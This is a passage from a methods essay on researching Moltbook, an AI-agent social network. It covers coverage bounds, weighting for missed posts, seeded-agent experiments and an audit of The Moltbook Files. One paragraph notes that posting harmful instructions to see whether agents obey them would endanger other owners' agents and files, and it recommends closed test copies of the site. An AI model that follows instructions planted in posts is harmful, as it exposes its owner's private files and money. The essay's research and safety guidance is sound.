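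**5. Provenance.** Each post could carry one of four labels: logged, if a record of the prompt exists; reported, if the owner has explained it; inferred, for example from its timing; or unknown. Most posts would be labeled unknown. Asking owners is slow but possible. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) identified 845 active agents with unusually distinctive posts, invited the owners of 285, and received 53 replies. Owners who reply may be more involved with their agents than those who don't.

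**6. Instructions and model.** A crawler can save Moltbook's instruction files each time it runs, with almost no extra work. Researchers could then match each post to the version in force when it was posted. They should record an agent's model as unknown unless they have better evidence than the agent's own description.

**7. Classifiers.** Because a random sample contains few examples of a rare trait, it is better to check flagged and unflagged posts separately. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of posts. A reader finds the trait in 120 of 200 flagged posts and in two of 200 unflagged ones. The estimated share is then

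0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95%

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged posts. With two cases in 200, the true rate among them could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. That range alone puts the overall share between about 3.1% and 6.4%.

Researchers should run the same classifier on agents' posts and comparable human posts. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a pattern is specific to agents or common in any online discussion of the same subject.

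**9. Credentials.** A public dataset should not contain working passwords or keys. Masking them is not enough if the dataset keeps each post's identifier, because anyone can use the identifier to look up the original while it is online. Researchers should therefore also report working credentials to Moltbook or the owner.

### Weighting for missing posts

If a crawl misses some kinds of post more often than others, researchers can give each captured post a weight of 1/π, where π is its probability of being captured. This is the Horvitz–Thompson method, named after two statisticians. The estimated number of posts with a trait is

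estimated total = y₁/π₁ + y₂/π₂ + …

where y is 1 for a captured post with the trait and 0 for one without it. The method works because a post with a 30% chance of capture is missing 70% of the time but counts as 3.33 posts when it is present. Over many crawls, it would count as one post on average.

In this invented example, the crawler misses most posts in busy hours, when the trait is more common.

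| | Quiet hours | Busy hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the site | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts with the trait | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Probability of capture | 90% | 30% | – |
| Captured posts | 5,400 | 1,200 | 6,600 |
| Captured posts with the trait | 270 | 240 | 510 |

The trait appears in 7.7% of captured posts but 11% of all posts. Weighting raises the two counts of captured posts with the trait from 270 to 300 and from 240 to 800, which gives the correct total of 1,100.

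The probability that a crawl captures a given post is rarely known in advance, but a second crawl can help to estimate it. If the second crawl contains 1,000 posts from busy hours and the first caught 300 of these, the first crawl's probability of capture in busy hours was about 30%. This assumes that the two crawls miss posts for unrelated reasons. If the same bursts of posting cause both to miss posts, the estimate will be too high.

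Weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of being captured. Suppose Moltbook also deleted 1,000 posts within seconds, before any crawler could capture them, and all of them had the trait. The true share would be 19%, but the weighted estimate would still be 11%.

If a crawler stores only the first 100 of a discussion's 1,000 comments, weighting each by ten gives the right number of comments but assumes that the other 900 are similar. They may not be, because accounts that watch for new posts probably write many of the earliest comments.

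### Worst-case bounds

When researchers don't know why posts are missing, they can assume first that none of the missing posts have the trait and then that all of them do, as with the agents that minimum-activity rules exclude. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. If c is coverage and p is the share among captured posts, then

c × p ≤ true share ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

De Marzo and colleagues' crawler missed about 15% of new posts from June onwards. A trait found in 10% of the captured posts would therefore appear in between 8.5% and 23.5% of all posts, depending on how many of the missed posts have it. The range is as wide as the missing share, here 15 points, however many posts the dataset contains.

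At lower coverage, the range can become so wide that it is almost useless. The dataset in *Behind the Prompt*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, has a reported coverage of 51.7%, though the true figure may be much higher. At 51.7%, the same 10% would mean that the true share could be anywhere from 5.2% to 53.5%. Surveys of owners have even lower coverage. If, hypothetically, 30 of the 53 owners who replied in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* had said that they often choose their agent's topics, the share among all 285 invited owners could be anywhere from 10.5% to 91.9%.

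An explicit assumption about the missing posts can narrow the range. Suppose a study captures 85% of posts and finds a trait in 10% of them. If the trait is at least half as common and at most twice as common in missing posts as in captured ones, it appears in 9.3% to 11.5% of all posts. Readers who doubt the assumption can replace it and redo the calculation. Such assumptions matter most for rare themes. At the same coverage, a theme found in 0.43% of captured posts could appear in up to 15.4% of all posts, but that maximum falls to 0.56% if the theme is at most three times as common in missing posts as in captured ones.

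Bounds also help with claims about change. If a trait rises from 10% to 14% of captured posts while coverage stays at 85%, its share of all posts could be anywhere from 8.5% to 23.5% at first and from 11.9% to 26.9% later. These ranges overlap, so the rise could come entirely from changes in which posts the crawler missed.

### Experiments with seeded agents

The strongest way to study what models are disposed to do is to put known agents on the platform. Researchers choose each agent's model, personality file and checklist, register the agents, randomise one factor across them, and log every prompt. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) offers a template from research on recommendation systems. It gives several agents the same persona and randomises an attribute that the platform can see, such as age or location. Any systematic difference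 in the recommendations then comes from that attribute.

On Moltbook, researchers could vary the language model, running half of their seeded agents on one model and half on another, with everything else the same. They would then apply one classifier to the seeded agents' posts and to a random sample of the site's posts from the same weeks. If the seeded agents, which would have no orders from an owner, discussed consciousness as often as the rest of the site, such orders would not be needed to explain the theme. If they discussed it much less, owners' orders would be one possible explanation, along with different models and personas.

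The closest study to this design so far is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, by five researchers at Columbia University. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on the live site for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One was a control with default settings, four had different personality files, four had different models, and four had different rules about memory and autonomy.

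Personality had the largest effect on the length of posts and comments. An agent instructed in its file to speak rarely averaged nine words, and one designed to explain things averaged 261. Averages for the four agents with different models ranged from 96 words for GPT 5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7. Averages for the agents with different memory and autonomy rules ranged only from 66 to 93.

But each condition had only one agent. Hundreds of sessions show precisely how that agent behaved, but not how much a second agent with the same settings would have differed. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between nine and 261 words, because the gap is so large and follows so closely from the personality files. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The paper suggests that lack of memory prevents habits from forming, since one agent without memory posted or commented in 11 submolts,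 compared with eight for the control, but the other agent without memory visited only five.

In the model comparison, the control was told to engage according to its personality file, while the other agents were told only to engage with the platform. This small difference in prompts could explain part of any difference between the control's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other four models. It does not affect comparisons among those four. The study also compares its agents only with one another, so it does not show which settings best reproduce what agents outside the study post.

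A larger experiment would need several agents per condition. A common rule for the number in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation among agents with identical settings and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If identical agents differ by a standard deviation of 40 words, 16 agents per group are enough to detect a difference of 40 words, and 64 are enough for 20.

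Two groups of 16, with 400 sessions for each member, would need 12,800 sessions, about two and a half times as many as the Columbia study. At an illustrative five US cents per session, that would cost $640. The price depends on the model and on how much earlier text it reprocesses. In the Columbia study, this text could reach 200,000 tokens for some models.

Finding owners for the agents may be harder than paying for the sessions. The Columbia researchers describe a policy of one agent per human, which Moltbook checks through X accounts. An experiment with 32 agents would therefore need 32 volunteers or Meta's permission. Researchers should check the site's current terms first, since an experiment that breaks them may lose its accounts halfway through.

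Seeded agents can affect people who never agreed to take part. Other agents run on their owners' computers, sometimes with access to private files, and their owners pay for the text they process. An experiment should therefore never post instructions that would be harmful to follow, even to find out whether agents obey them. Researchers should run such tests on a closed copy of the site. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users harmless symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be human or automated. They conclude that platforms need to label automated agents clearly. On Moltbook, a useful label would identify an agent as part of an experiment. The label might change how others respond, but comparisons between the groups remain fair if every seeded agent carries it.

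Experiments also add to the data that other researchers collect. The Columbia checklist had each agent comment on three posts per session, for up to 15,600 comments in all. That is about 0.1% of the 15 million comments then on the site, but many such experiments at once could noticeably affect the data. Researchers should publish the names of their agents afterwards so that others can exclude those agents.

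### An audit of *The Moltbook Files*

This audit covers both the dataset Brach and colleagues published from Moltbook's first 12 days and their experiment training a language model on it.

| Standard | What the study does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and population | States the period and warns that later results may differ, but also draws conclusions about unprompted agents | Partly |
| 2. Coverage | Notes that deleted posts are missing, but gives no coverage figure | Partly |
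| 3. Random sample | Analyses all collected posts, so it does not depend on top-ranked ones | Yes |
| 4. Owners | Counts 34,905 authors, but not their owners | No |
| 5. Provenance | Cites evidence that owners often trigger posts, but labels none | No |
| 6. Instructions and model | Publishes the time of each post, but no instruction versions or models | No |
| 7. Classifiers | Uses ready-made sentiment and emotion classifiers and reports no hand check of them | No |
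| 8. Human text | Uses Reddit as a control for training, but not for sentiment | Partly |
| 9. Credentials | Masks credentials and personal data, but keeps post identifiers | Mostly |

The study fully meets only the third standard, but it partly meets the last two. Its Reddit control changed the main conclusion. Its software masked 13,373 items, including 140 strings that looked like passwords, 48 that looked like API keys and seven recovery phrases for crypto wallets. The pattern for API keys finds only keys with a particular prefix, so it would miss other formats. Brach and colleagues warn that the masking makes mistakes and that the data may not be anonymous. They promise to act on removal requests within 30 days.

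Coverage is a greater weakness. Brach and colleagues aimed to collect nearly every public post, but they appear to have collected about 63%, based on a comparison with De Marzo and colleagues' dataset. They found that 19.5% of the posts in their sample were positive, but at that coverage the share for the whole site could be anywhere from 12% to 49%. The true figure is probably much closer to 19.5%, but it is impossible to tell how close without knowing which posts are missing.

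Two other figures need more explanation. The study describes its data as spam-filtered, but the filter removed only 46 of 2.66 million text fields, and token-minting commands are still one of the most prominent topics. It also reports that 14,122 authors posted more than ten times per hour, although most authors wrote fewer than ten posts in total. The likely reason is that two posts five minutes apart count as a rate of 24 per hour.

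The missing information about owners, provenance and instructions hardly affects the study's main result. Brach and colleagues wanted to know whether Moltbook's text is worse training data than Reddit's, and the answer does not depend on who ordered a post. The missing information matters much more for their suggestion that agents left to converse on their own default to a curious, approving or neutral tone, because the dataset does not show which agents were left on their own, and Moltbook's instructions changed twice during the 12 days.

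### Would these standards stop fast work?

Moltbook was busiest in its first weeks, and a researcher who waited for a complete set of methods would have missed that period. A demanding checklist could also favour large teams, since a student working alone cannot easily survey owners or run dozens of agents.

The standards apply to what researchers claim, and they need not delay data collection. Speed helps with some of them, because deleted posts and old instruction files may be impossible to recover later. A crawler should start saving posts and instruction files on the first day. Stating the claim, reporting known gaps and reading a random sample add a few days at most. One researcher, whose early analysis found a desire for self-improvement in half of all posts, later judged that one day spent on test cases would have exposed the problem. De Marzo and colleagues published their first paper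 within about two weeks of the launch and disclosed in it that they had only about 24% of the comments.

Tracing the provenance of posts and gathering information about the agents' owners take longer. Recruitment for the survey of owners lasted from 14 August to 1 September. An early paper can mark both provenance and owners as unknown and describe only what appeared on the site, which would meet the standards for that claim. Later work could test whether the models themselves were responsible for what appeared.

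Urgent warnings can meet a lower standard. If an agent posts a working password or code that exploits a security flaw, a researcher should report it as soon as they have confirmed that the post is authentic and the danger is real. Researchers can estimate how often agents do this later, with a proper sample.
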